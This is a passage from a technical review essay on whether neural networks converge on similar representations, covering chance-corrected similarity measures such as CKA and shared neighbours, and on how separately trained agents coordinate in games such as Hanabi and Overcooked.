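$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

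where s is the original score. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of large models scores 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent rise with size is gone.

### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. They paired language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models from five families, which gave 204 pairs. The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance levels could differ widely between pairs. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

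| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The formula for unbiased CKA already subtracts the average chance level. Procrustes measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other. The researchers calculated it only for a smaller set of pairs. The pattern was similar for models of video and text, although the rise in shared neighbours appeared only with the larger video models.

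After the correction, all 204 pairs were still more alike than chance, by both local and global measures. Vision and language models may therefore still have a common global geometry, but more capable models do not clearly share more of it. That last claim is a little strong for linear CKA, where the correlation of 0.45 is well above zero.

Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry of their representations. The Platonic hypothesis implies the weaker claim that networks agree on neighbours, because two representations with the same distances between inputs also have the same neighbours.

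They also argue that models disagree about local distances. A version of CKA that responds almost only to very close points gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0. This is weak evidence because, with such a narrow focus, nearly every input counts as similar only to itself in any network, which leaves little to compare.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

The shared-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the points.

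In the four rooms, A's tree has both of its short east–west links and one north–south link. C's tree has both north–south links and one east–west link. The trees share two of their three links, although A and C have no nearest neighbours in common. (Chance would give one and a half.)

For vision and language models, tree overlap generally rose with capability after calibration, as shared neighbours did. You and colleagues conclude that convergence on relations between inputs is global as well as local. They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how closely the two models agreed on its length:

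$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d_X - \log d_Y\rvert}{t}\right)$$

where the lengths d are rescaled within each model and t sets the tolerance. As t shrank from 1 to 0.01 and 0.0001, alignment weakened and its rise with capability flattened. But these settings are severe. If two lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1 and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01, which the paper describes as moderate. The stricter results show that the models don't agree on distances to within a per cent or so, and say little about rough agreement.

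Shi and colleagues object that the minimum spanning tree captures less global structure than it appears to. If no two distances are equal, the tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up a median of about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two models' trees. The other links, which join separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in over 90 per cent of pairs, but the test of whether this overlap grows with model size was inconclusive.

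Their broader explanation is that the criteria for similarity form a lattice, an ordering in which some criteria are stronger than others and some are not comparable. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest is exact agreement on all distances, followed by agreement on the order of those distances from shortest to longest. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on trees are both weaker still, and neither implies the other. Two models can pass a weak criterion and fail a stronger one, so researchers who use different measures can reach opposite conclusions about the same models without making a mistake.

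### Can the correction itself mislead?

Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating the best score over all layers can subtract too much. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which are those that use the most directions, but the best real match may be in other layers. In four families of language models, they measured the rank correlation between model size and linear CKA with vision models.

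| Language models | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. Their conclusion that global convergence remains an open question seems right, though two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

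Shi and colleagues' results also weaken the case for local convergence, because they show that even the trend that remains after calibration can depend on a data-cleaning step. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activity values before scaling each representation to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours.

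Calibration should hardly affect unbiased CKA, because its average over shuffles is zero whatever the width. In these four families, calibration changed its trend by no more than 0.06, but in the comparison by Gröger and colleagues, it lowered the trend from 0.65 to −0.01. They tracked capability across families instead of size within one, but that doesn't obviously explain the discrepancy.

The score also depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Alexei Efros and others reported that the neighbour score between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues found the same fall, from a median of 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, using ten neighbours in each case. The score falls partly because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer than the ten nearest of 256, so the models must agree on finer distinctions.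 When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the score was almost stable. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours also rose from about 2.3 times the chance level to about 14 times.

### A linear explanation for shared neighbours

Why might models agree on neighbours but not on distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, model a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input X:

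$$f(X) = A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big) + \eta$$

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) gives a particular model's weight for each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the model's directions, and η is noise.

If the directions for different attributes are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two representations depends mainly on the attributes the two objects share. Suppose a freezer has three of a fridge's four attributes and a white sofa has only one. The freezer will be closer to the fridge than the sofa is, unless the model gives whiteness far more weight than everything else. How much closer depends on the weights, which vary between models.

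Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each representation as a few active features. These features were often more alike between vision and language models than the original representations were. Language models and text-embedding models were also more closely aligned on common words. This pattern was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word four times as common has half the noise.

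They dispute Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect, arguing that real representations are far from random. They say wider layers have room for directions that are closer to perpendicular, which makes models truly more alike. That may well happen, but width could raise both the real similarity and the chance level, so a correction is still needed. The permutation test shuffles real representations and keeps all their internal structure, so its chance level doesn't depend on treating activity as random numbers.

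All four papers find or predict that models agree more reliably on which points are neighbours than on exact distances. They disagree mainly about whether the wider layout converges. Gröger et al. find little evidence that it does, You et al. find that models converge on which points are connected but not on the distances between them, and Shi et al. think existing tests cannot show whether it does.

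### Untrained networks that score higher

Similarity above chance may still come from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. As a baseline, they also compared untrained, randomly weighted versions of the models. Across a core group of 14 models, linear CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. The nearest-neighbour score was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics rather than convergence on a model of reality.

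The averages fit the first part of this conclusion, but the second part doesn't follow. Suppose two untrained robots respond only to the brightness of the camera image, and their CKA is 1. After training, both ignore brightness and represent the rooms in slightly different ways, and their CKA falls to 0.8, even though they learned everything they now share. To attribute the 0.612 to architecture, we would need to compare trained models with untrained ones. If a trained model were as similar to another family's untrained network as to its trained one, that would be good evidence that training had added nothing.

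The CKA figures are also not corrected for chance. With 800 problems, two unrelated layers of 3,200 independent units each would score about 0.8. Real units are not independent, so the chance level depends on how many directions a layer uses, which training may change. Chance cannot explain the neighbour scores, because choosing five neighbours at random from 800 problems would give only about 0.006. The untrained networks must therefore share something, most likely the input itself. Problems with similar wording or length may stay similar when random weights process them.

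The choice of layers could also matter. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, higher than the average for untrained models.

The claims about reasoning rest on other comparisons. Models were more alike on problems that at most 4 of the 14 solved (0.897) than on those that at least 10 solved (0.830), although in mathematics the order was reversed (0.76 and 0.89). Pairs of models were also more alike on problems they answered differently (0.951) than on problems they answered the same way (0.906), so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two models agree. But each comparison uses different sets of problems, and smaller sets have higher chance scores, so these figures need correction too.

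Usama and Chang also trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be right. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before the point where such a probe beat chance, and 0.274 in the layers after it. When applied to other models, the probe was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent on a larger set of problems.

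The study infers that models share information about correctness but make little use of it. A signal that predicts whether an answer will be right is different from the reasoning that produces it. The signal could simply reflect how hard a problem looks, in which case removing it would leave the solution intact. The study gives good reason to doubt that similar representations lead to similar answers, but it doesn't test whether two models reached an answer by the same steps.

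### Correlation and content

Even a perfectly corrected similarity score doesn't establish what the networks represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take this objection from the philosophy of mind. Jerry Fodor asked why a mental state that dogs usually cause should count as representing dogs. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, we could call the state an error, or we could say that it correctly represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Correlation alone can't determine which description is right, and Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

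Suppose two robots each have a unit that is active when the fridge is in view, and also when the sun shines on a white wardrobe. The units match exactly, so every similarity score is perfect. But we can't tell from the scores whether both robots represent the fridge and sometimes mistake the wardrobe for it, or correctly represent tall white objects.

One response, teleosemantics, ties content to function, so that a state represents what it evolved to help an organism respond to. Networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that such functions can also come from learning and feedback. Content then depends on what the rest of the system does with a state. Landau and Keren therefore call for studies of particular tasks and causal mechanisms instead of similarity in the abstract. Reward-trained agents seem well suited to such studies because their training defines success.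 If a robot goes to the wardrobe, earns nothing and learns to stop going there, there is some reason to call the earlier activity a mistake.

The objection targets the claim that models converge on the structure of reality. It has less force against the weaker claim that they learn similar statistics, which Landau and Keren accept as another reading of the hypothesis. They also present the chance correction as a practical case of the disjunction problem, but the two problems are separate. The correction uses shuffling to test whether two networks match by accident. The robots' units match because of the white surfaces in the flat, yet what those units represent is still unsettled.

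### Controls for a study of agents

To show that robots trained to find different objects in a flat come to represent the flat similarly, researchers should first measure how similar untrained copies of the networks are on the same images, and how similar the trained networks are to the untrained ones. If two trained networks are no more alike than a trained and an untrained one, the similarity probably comes from the images or the architecture.

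They also need several robots with the same target and different seeds, as in the navigation experiments by Wijmans and colleagues. This baseline depends on the training settings. When Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders by plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite amount of data they tried. With a penalty on large weights, pairs reliably reached 0.99 with 4,096 or more examples. All the robots should therefore be trained with the same penalties, or a difference in training could look like a difference between targets.

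The scores need a permutation test that suits the data. Consecutive camera images from one walk through the flat are nearly identical, so shuffling them one by one would make the chance level look too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve such dependence, which here could mean shuffling whole walks of equal length. Choosing the layers in advance avoids searching for the best match. The number of images, the number of neighbours and the preprocessing can each change the result, so the researchers should vary them and report the effects.

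All the robots should receive the same test images, with equal numbers from each room. The images should show states that no robot met in training, such as new positions and furniture arrangements. For layers with memory, the robots should also follow the same recorded route, as in Liu and Borisyuk's maze.

Finally, the researchers should test whether the robots use the representations they share. They could connect the front half of one robot's network to the back half of another's and measure how much reward is lost, using an untrained front half as a control. They could also delete the shared directions from a robot's network activity and see whether it still finds its target, then compare this with deleting other directions that carry as much information about the rooms. Adding a white wardrobe to the flat would help show whether the robots had been looking for the fridge or for any large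 white object.

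## Whether agents need similar representations to work together

Agents that have mastered the same cooperative game in separate training runs often fail when they play it together. Researchers measure this by comparing an agent's self-play score, earned with the partner it trained with, to its cross-play score, earned with a partner from a separate training run. Agents with a large gap between the two scores may still represent the game in the same way and have settled on different ways of playing it, so the gap alone doesn't show that their representations differ.

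### Two identical levers

Suppose two robots stand in separate rooms, each in front of a left lever and a right lever. They earn 1 point if they pull matching levers and nothing otherwise. One pair trained together might settle on left, and another pair on right. Each pair scores 1 in self-play, when its own members play together, but if the two pairs swap members, both new pairs score 0. If half of many such pairs settle on each lever, the average score in cross-play, when robots from different pairs play together, is 0.5, which is what they would average by pulling levers at random.

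Pulling left is a convention. It works only because the partner does the same, and nothing about the task makes it better than pulling right.

If a third lever is added that pays 0.9 when both robots pull it, robots that train together still do best with one of the first two. A robot that has to work with a stranger should pull the third, because it is the only lever that differs from the others in a way both robots can recognise. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with ten levers, nine that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random earn 0.11 on average. In this problem, called zero-shot coordination, the agents' designers may agree on a learning method beforehand, but not on what the agents will do.

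Their method, Other-Play, relies on symmetries, relabellings that leave the game unchanged, like the one that matched mirror-image rooms in the maze experiments. Ordinary training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward of two policies playing together. Other-Play maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\big)$$

where Φ is the set of symmetries and φ is one of them, picked at random. In the lever game, φ either swaps left and right or leaves them alone. If both policies pull left, the relabelled partner pulls right half the time, so the expected reward is 0.5. No symmetry moves the third lever, so pulling it earns 0.9, and Other-Play chooses it. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers both use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another learning method.

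### Hanabi and Other-Play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. A player can spend a turn on a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Players can also give hints additional meanings. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

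Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so during training Other-Play gives each agent its own random relabelling of the colours in every game. A convention that depends on blue then fails, because what one agent sees as blue may be red to the other.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tried an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether each of their cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each combination they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four slightly different networks.

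| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the failures in cross-play. The auxiliary task helped a great deal even though it contains no information about symmetries. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards.

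Other-Play does not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule is arbitrary, but Other-Play does not remove it because swapping the colours leaves it unchanged. In cross-play, agents trained with Other-Play coordinated almost perfectly when they used the simplest networks, but less well as the networks became more complicated and their strategies more varied.

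Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had a cross-play score of 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, so doing well with near-copies did not mean it would do well with people.

### Closing the gap in Hanabi

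In three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a much smaller gap for its method, which first trains an agent that uses no conventions and then builds further levels on it.

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got even better results by changing one setting of ordinary PPO, the entropy coefficient α. PPO usually includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its probability over several actions, and α sets the size of this bonus.

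The two-lever game shows why a larger bonus might help. If the partner pulls left with probability q, pulling left earns 2q − 1 more than pulling right. With the bonus, training can settle only where each robot's probability p of pulling left satisfies

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2q-1)/\alpha}}$$

and the same holds with p and q exchanged. If α is below 0.5, the equations have one solution in which both robots usually pull left and another in which both usually pull right, so different training runs can end up with different conventions. Above 0.5, the only solution is an even split.

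Forkel and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind exists in a broad class of cooperative games. Above it, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that policy respects every symmetry. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation, which neural networks don't have. A high bonus makes agents act partly at random, so the researchers had them always take their most probable action after training.

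In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with α = 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With α = 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. The previous best cross-play score was 24.30. In the five-player game, the lower setting gave a cross-play score of only 0.32, while α = 0.08 gave 21.27. These are averages over four or five seeds, but the cross-play differences between settings are large.

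A high bonus does not always lead to the best policy for playing with strangers. In the game with three levers, if a partner pulls each lever about a third of the time, the first two are worth 0.33 each and the third is worth 0.30. The robots' most probable actions are therefore still the two identical levers, and strangers earn 0.5 when they could earn 0.9. Forkel and colleagues give a similar example, and also found that in Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that agents could no longer learn to play well.

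All these tests used agents trained with much the same code, whereas agents that meet as strangers in practice would probably come from different programmers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues therefore wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), varying details such as the network's memory, the initial weights and the discount factor. Eleven learned to play well enough to be worth testing. Agents scored 4.89 on average with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. This suggests that small programming differences need not stop agents from working together, though one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game.

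### What a failed partnership reveals

Poor cross-play does not by itself show that agents represent their environment differently. The robots that pull left and right could have identical hidden layers and differ only in their output weights. Their CKA would then be 1 in every hidden layer, but they would earn nothing together. Two robots with completely different representations would still earn 0.9 if both pulled the third lever.

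In Hanabi, an agent's conventions are harder to separate from its representations. An agent that takes a hint to mean "play your second card" has learned something about that card, so its convention may well affect how it represents its own hand. It could still represent the cards it can see in the same way as an agent with other conventions. Hu and colleagues compared how agents responded to hints, but not their hidden layers, so the scores don't show whether agents with different conventions represent the game differently.

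Some failures with new partners have little to do with conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses any one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, whichever button she chose. Bob could therefore succeed with any Alice, but a Bob trained with only one learned the few bulbs she happened to light instead of the general rule, and he failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

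Gessler and colleagues suspected the same problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They collected situations that arose when separately trained agents played together and used them as starting points for further self-play, so the agents still never trained with an unfamiliar partner.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added starting points: self-play | Added starting points: cross-play |
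|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the two other standard kitchens, there was hardly any gap to begin with. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failures came from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is therefore a poor test of coordination. I'd expect

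 some of the improvement to have another cause, though, because the added situations came from games between the different agents and may have carried traces of each other's habits. A sizeable gap also remained in two of the kitchens.

### One partner in many environments

If agents fail to work with unfamiliar partners because they have learned too narrowly, varying the environment during training might help as much as varying the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by training agents in self-play, with a single partner, on a new layout in every episode.

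The first experiment used a small grid where two agents have to reach different green squares. Both agents lose 1 point per step and receive 3 points for every step they spend on the right squares. On a fixed layout, one pair may learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. An ideal agent would take three steps to arrive and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97, for a total of 191 out of 200, or 0.955. Agents trained on varied layouts scored 0.931 on a layout they had never seen, with partners they had not trained with.

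A harder version also rewarded the agents for reaching two pink squares. The comparison included ordinary self-play and a method that trains one agent with a varied population of partners, both on a single layout.

| Training | Strangers on the fixed layout | Strangers on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| One partner, many layouts | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Many partners, one layout | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| One partner, one layout | 0.083 | 0.004 |

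The fixed layout was new to the first group but familiar to the other two, so the result in the first column is more impressive. The result in the second column is less surprising, since agents trained on one layout did not need to learn about others.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens, and left the five standard ones out of training. Their agents averaged 130.5 points in the standard kitchens with partners they had not met in training, more than agents that had trained in those kitchens. Extra training in one kitchen raised the score there but lowered it in new kitchens. When agents trained in varied kitchens with a partner that acted partly at random, their average in the standard kitchens fell to 28.2. The researchers think this combination needs larger networks and more training.

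Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on many kitchens scored higher with people than those trained with a population of partners. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, the best existing method, but the E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents trained on many kitchens as better partners than the E3T agents, which bumped into people more often.

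Varying the environment may work by making conventions useless. If the green squares move every time, "red goes up" stops working, and an agent has to respond to where its partner is heading. But variety can only remove conventions that depend on the layout. A rule such as "always pass on the left" works in every kitchen, so two groups of agents could still settle on opposite sides. Gessler and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler explanation, that agents trained in many kitchens meet fewer unfamiliar situations. Jha and colleagues' experiments did not separate the two explanations or test whether the agents' representations had become more alike.

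### Joining parts of different agents

Agents that cooperate through actions don't need access to each other's hidden layers. Compatible representations matter much more if one robot's network has to use another's internal activity directly, such as when an engineer connects one robot's camera module to another's controller.

One way to make this possible is to describe each state by its relation to a few reference states that both robots know. Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, credits this approach, known as relative representations, to Moschella and colleagues. In its usual form, the new code for a state x lists its cosine similarities to the reference states, or anchors:

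$$r(x) = \big(\cos(f(x), f(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(f(x), f(a_k))\big)$$

After subtracting the mean from the four-room codes of agents A, B and C, we can describe each room by its cosine similarities to two anchors, the southwest and southeast rooms. The northwest room becomes (−0.6, −1) for both A and B, because cosines ignore rotation and uniform scaling. A controller trained on A's relative code could therefore use B's without further training. For C, whose code stretches one axis, the northwest room becomes (0.6, −1), so the same controller might fail.

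A fitted affine map can undo the stretch if there are enough matched states to determine the map. A layer with d units generally requires at least d + 1 matched states, which means three rooms here and several hundred images for a typical layer. Fewer are enough only if the map is restricted.

In the driving experiments by Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, such a map restored most of the hybrid agents' performance, but it helped much less in LunarLander. So the map restores performance if the front half has kept the information the controller needs, matched observations are available to fit the map, and the task tolerates small errors. The failed hybrids of world models suggest that even a trained nonlinear adapter cannot always make up for a mismatch. Even a successful hybrid is one agent made of two halves rather than two agents that cooperate.

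### Similar language models as partners

Potter and colleagues looked for a direct link between representational similarity and cooperation. They paired 23 open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with each other and with themselves, which gave 276 pairs. They measured similarity by averaging linear CKA over every combination of layers, so even identical models scored below 1. Scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92.

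The pairs played four games:

- In word guessing, one model picked a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the other had to guess the word from the hint and its first letter.
- In a public goods game, each model chose how much money to put into a shared pot, which grew by 30 per cent and was then split equally. Each dollar a model put in returned only 65 cents to it, but 65 cents to its partner as well.
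- In divide-a-dollar, each model demanded a share of a dollar, and both received nothing if the demands added up to more than a dollar.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each model tried to name a number close to two thirds of the average of both numbers.

Pairs of models with more similar representations did better in all four games. The predicted number of correct word guesses was about 66 per cent higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. The effect was smallest in the beauty contest, where the best strategy is for both players to choose 0 and some models chose 0 whatever their partner did.

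The models also brainstormed together before writing stories, biographies, haiku and reasons to take a holiday, and pairs of similar models produced less varied work. The effect was largest for haiku, where a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 would mean about 3.4 fewer distinct kinds of poem out of ten. Writing quality showed no consistent trend. An engineer might therefore prefer similar models for tasks that require agreement and dissimilar ones for tasks that benefit from variety.

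These results are correlations, but Potter and colleagues tested several simple explanations for them. Their analysis accounted for some models playing better than others regardless of partner. The association also remained after they controlled for differences in general knowledge scores and size, and for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family or split text into the same units. When they controlled for how far apart the models' choices were, the association remained in the public goods game and divide-a-dollar but not in the beauty contest.

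Training data is the obvious remaining explanation. Two models trained on similar texts are likely to develop similar representations and to associate the same words with one another. If both associate "bark" with "dog", they will do well at word guessing, and their similar training may also be why their CKA is high. Similarity in the early layers predicted cooperation best, which Potter and colleagues take as a sign that shared word meanings matter. They note that overlap in training data is among the factors they could not measure directly.

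There is also reason to doubt that geometric similarity could itself improve cooperation, because the models exchange only text. Braun and colleagues showed that one can rearrange a network's hidden representations without changing what it computes. If someone did this to one member of a pair, its CKA with its partner could fall sharply while its output, and therefore the pair's score, stayed the same. High CKA can still be a useful sign that two models will work well together, but any effect on cooperation has to come through the text they exchange.

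A better test would control how models become similar. Researchers could train many copies of a small model on texts that overlap to different degrees, then check whether CKA still predicted cooperation among pairs with the same overlap. If it didn't, shared data would be the more likely explanation.

### Agreeing only where the task requires it

Mastrogiovanni asks which differences between two agents' representations have to be resolved before they can act together. His main example is a hand-off, in which two robots prepare for an object to reach a certain point. Robot A represents the object's remaining distance d and its speed v. Robot B represents only the time τ left until the object arrives. These representations differ in form and even in the number of quantities, but each can be converted into an arrival time:

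$$q_A = t_A + \frac{d}{v}, \qquad q_B = t_B + \tau$$

where t_A and t_B are the times at which the robots made their observations.

Suppose A observes at second 10 that the object is 6 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, so it expects the object at second 13. B observes at second 11 and expects it in 2 seconds, which is also second 13. The robots agree, but if both have made the same error and the object arrives at second 15, both will reach for it two seconds too early.

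An error shared by both robots is harmless if they only have to move at the same moment, but it ruins the attempt if they have to catch the object. Comparing their estimates cannot reveal the error, because adding two seconds to both leaves the difference, q_A − q_B, unchanged.

Mastrogiovanni states the general condition as

$$\Omega_C(q) \subseteq [q]_\Theta$$

Here q is the pair of estimates. Ω_C(q) contains the pairs that the robots cannot tell apart from q by exchanging information, and [q]_Θ contains those that lead to the same result in the task. The robots have enough information if the first set lies inside the second. They can then disagree, or remain uncertain, about anything that does not affect the result.

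When the condition fails, the robots need further evidence from the environment, which Mastrogiovanni also calls an anchor. One anchor is enough in the example. If A sees the object pass a mark 4 metres from the hand-off point at second 13, still moving at 2 metres per second, it can correct its estimate to second 15. B can make the same correction because it knows that the two estimates should match. More generally, for smoothly varying quantities, the robots need at least as many independent measurements as there are directions in which their estimates could change that would affect the task but not the comparison.

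As Mastrogiovanni acknowledges, state abstractions already ignore distinctions that a task doesn't need. He extends this idea to the relation between two agents. This helps explain why the speaker and listener that represented only brightness could win every round, since winning didn't depend on what the photographs showed.

The theory has so far been worked out only for simple examples without trained networks. It also assumes someone knows how to convert each robot's representation into a common quantity and which errors the task can tolerate. For trained robots, researchers would have to find out both by experiment, for instance by altering one robot's hidden activity in a chosen direction and checking whether the pair's reward changes.
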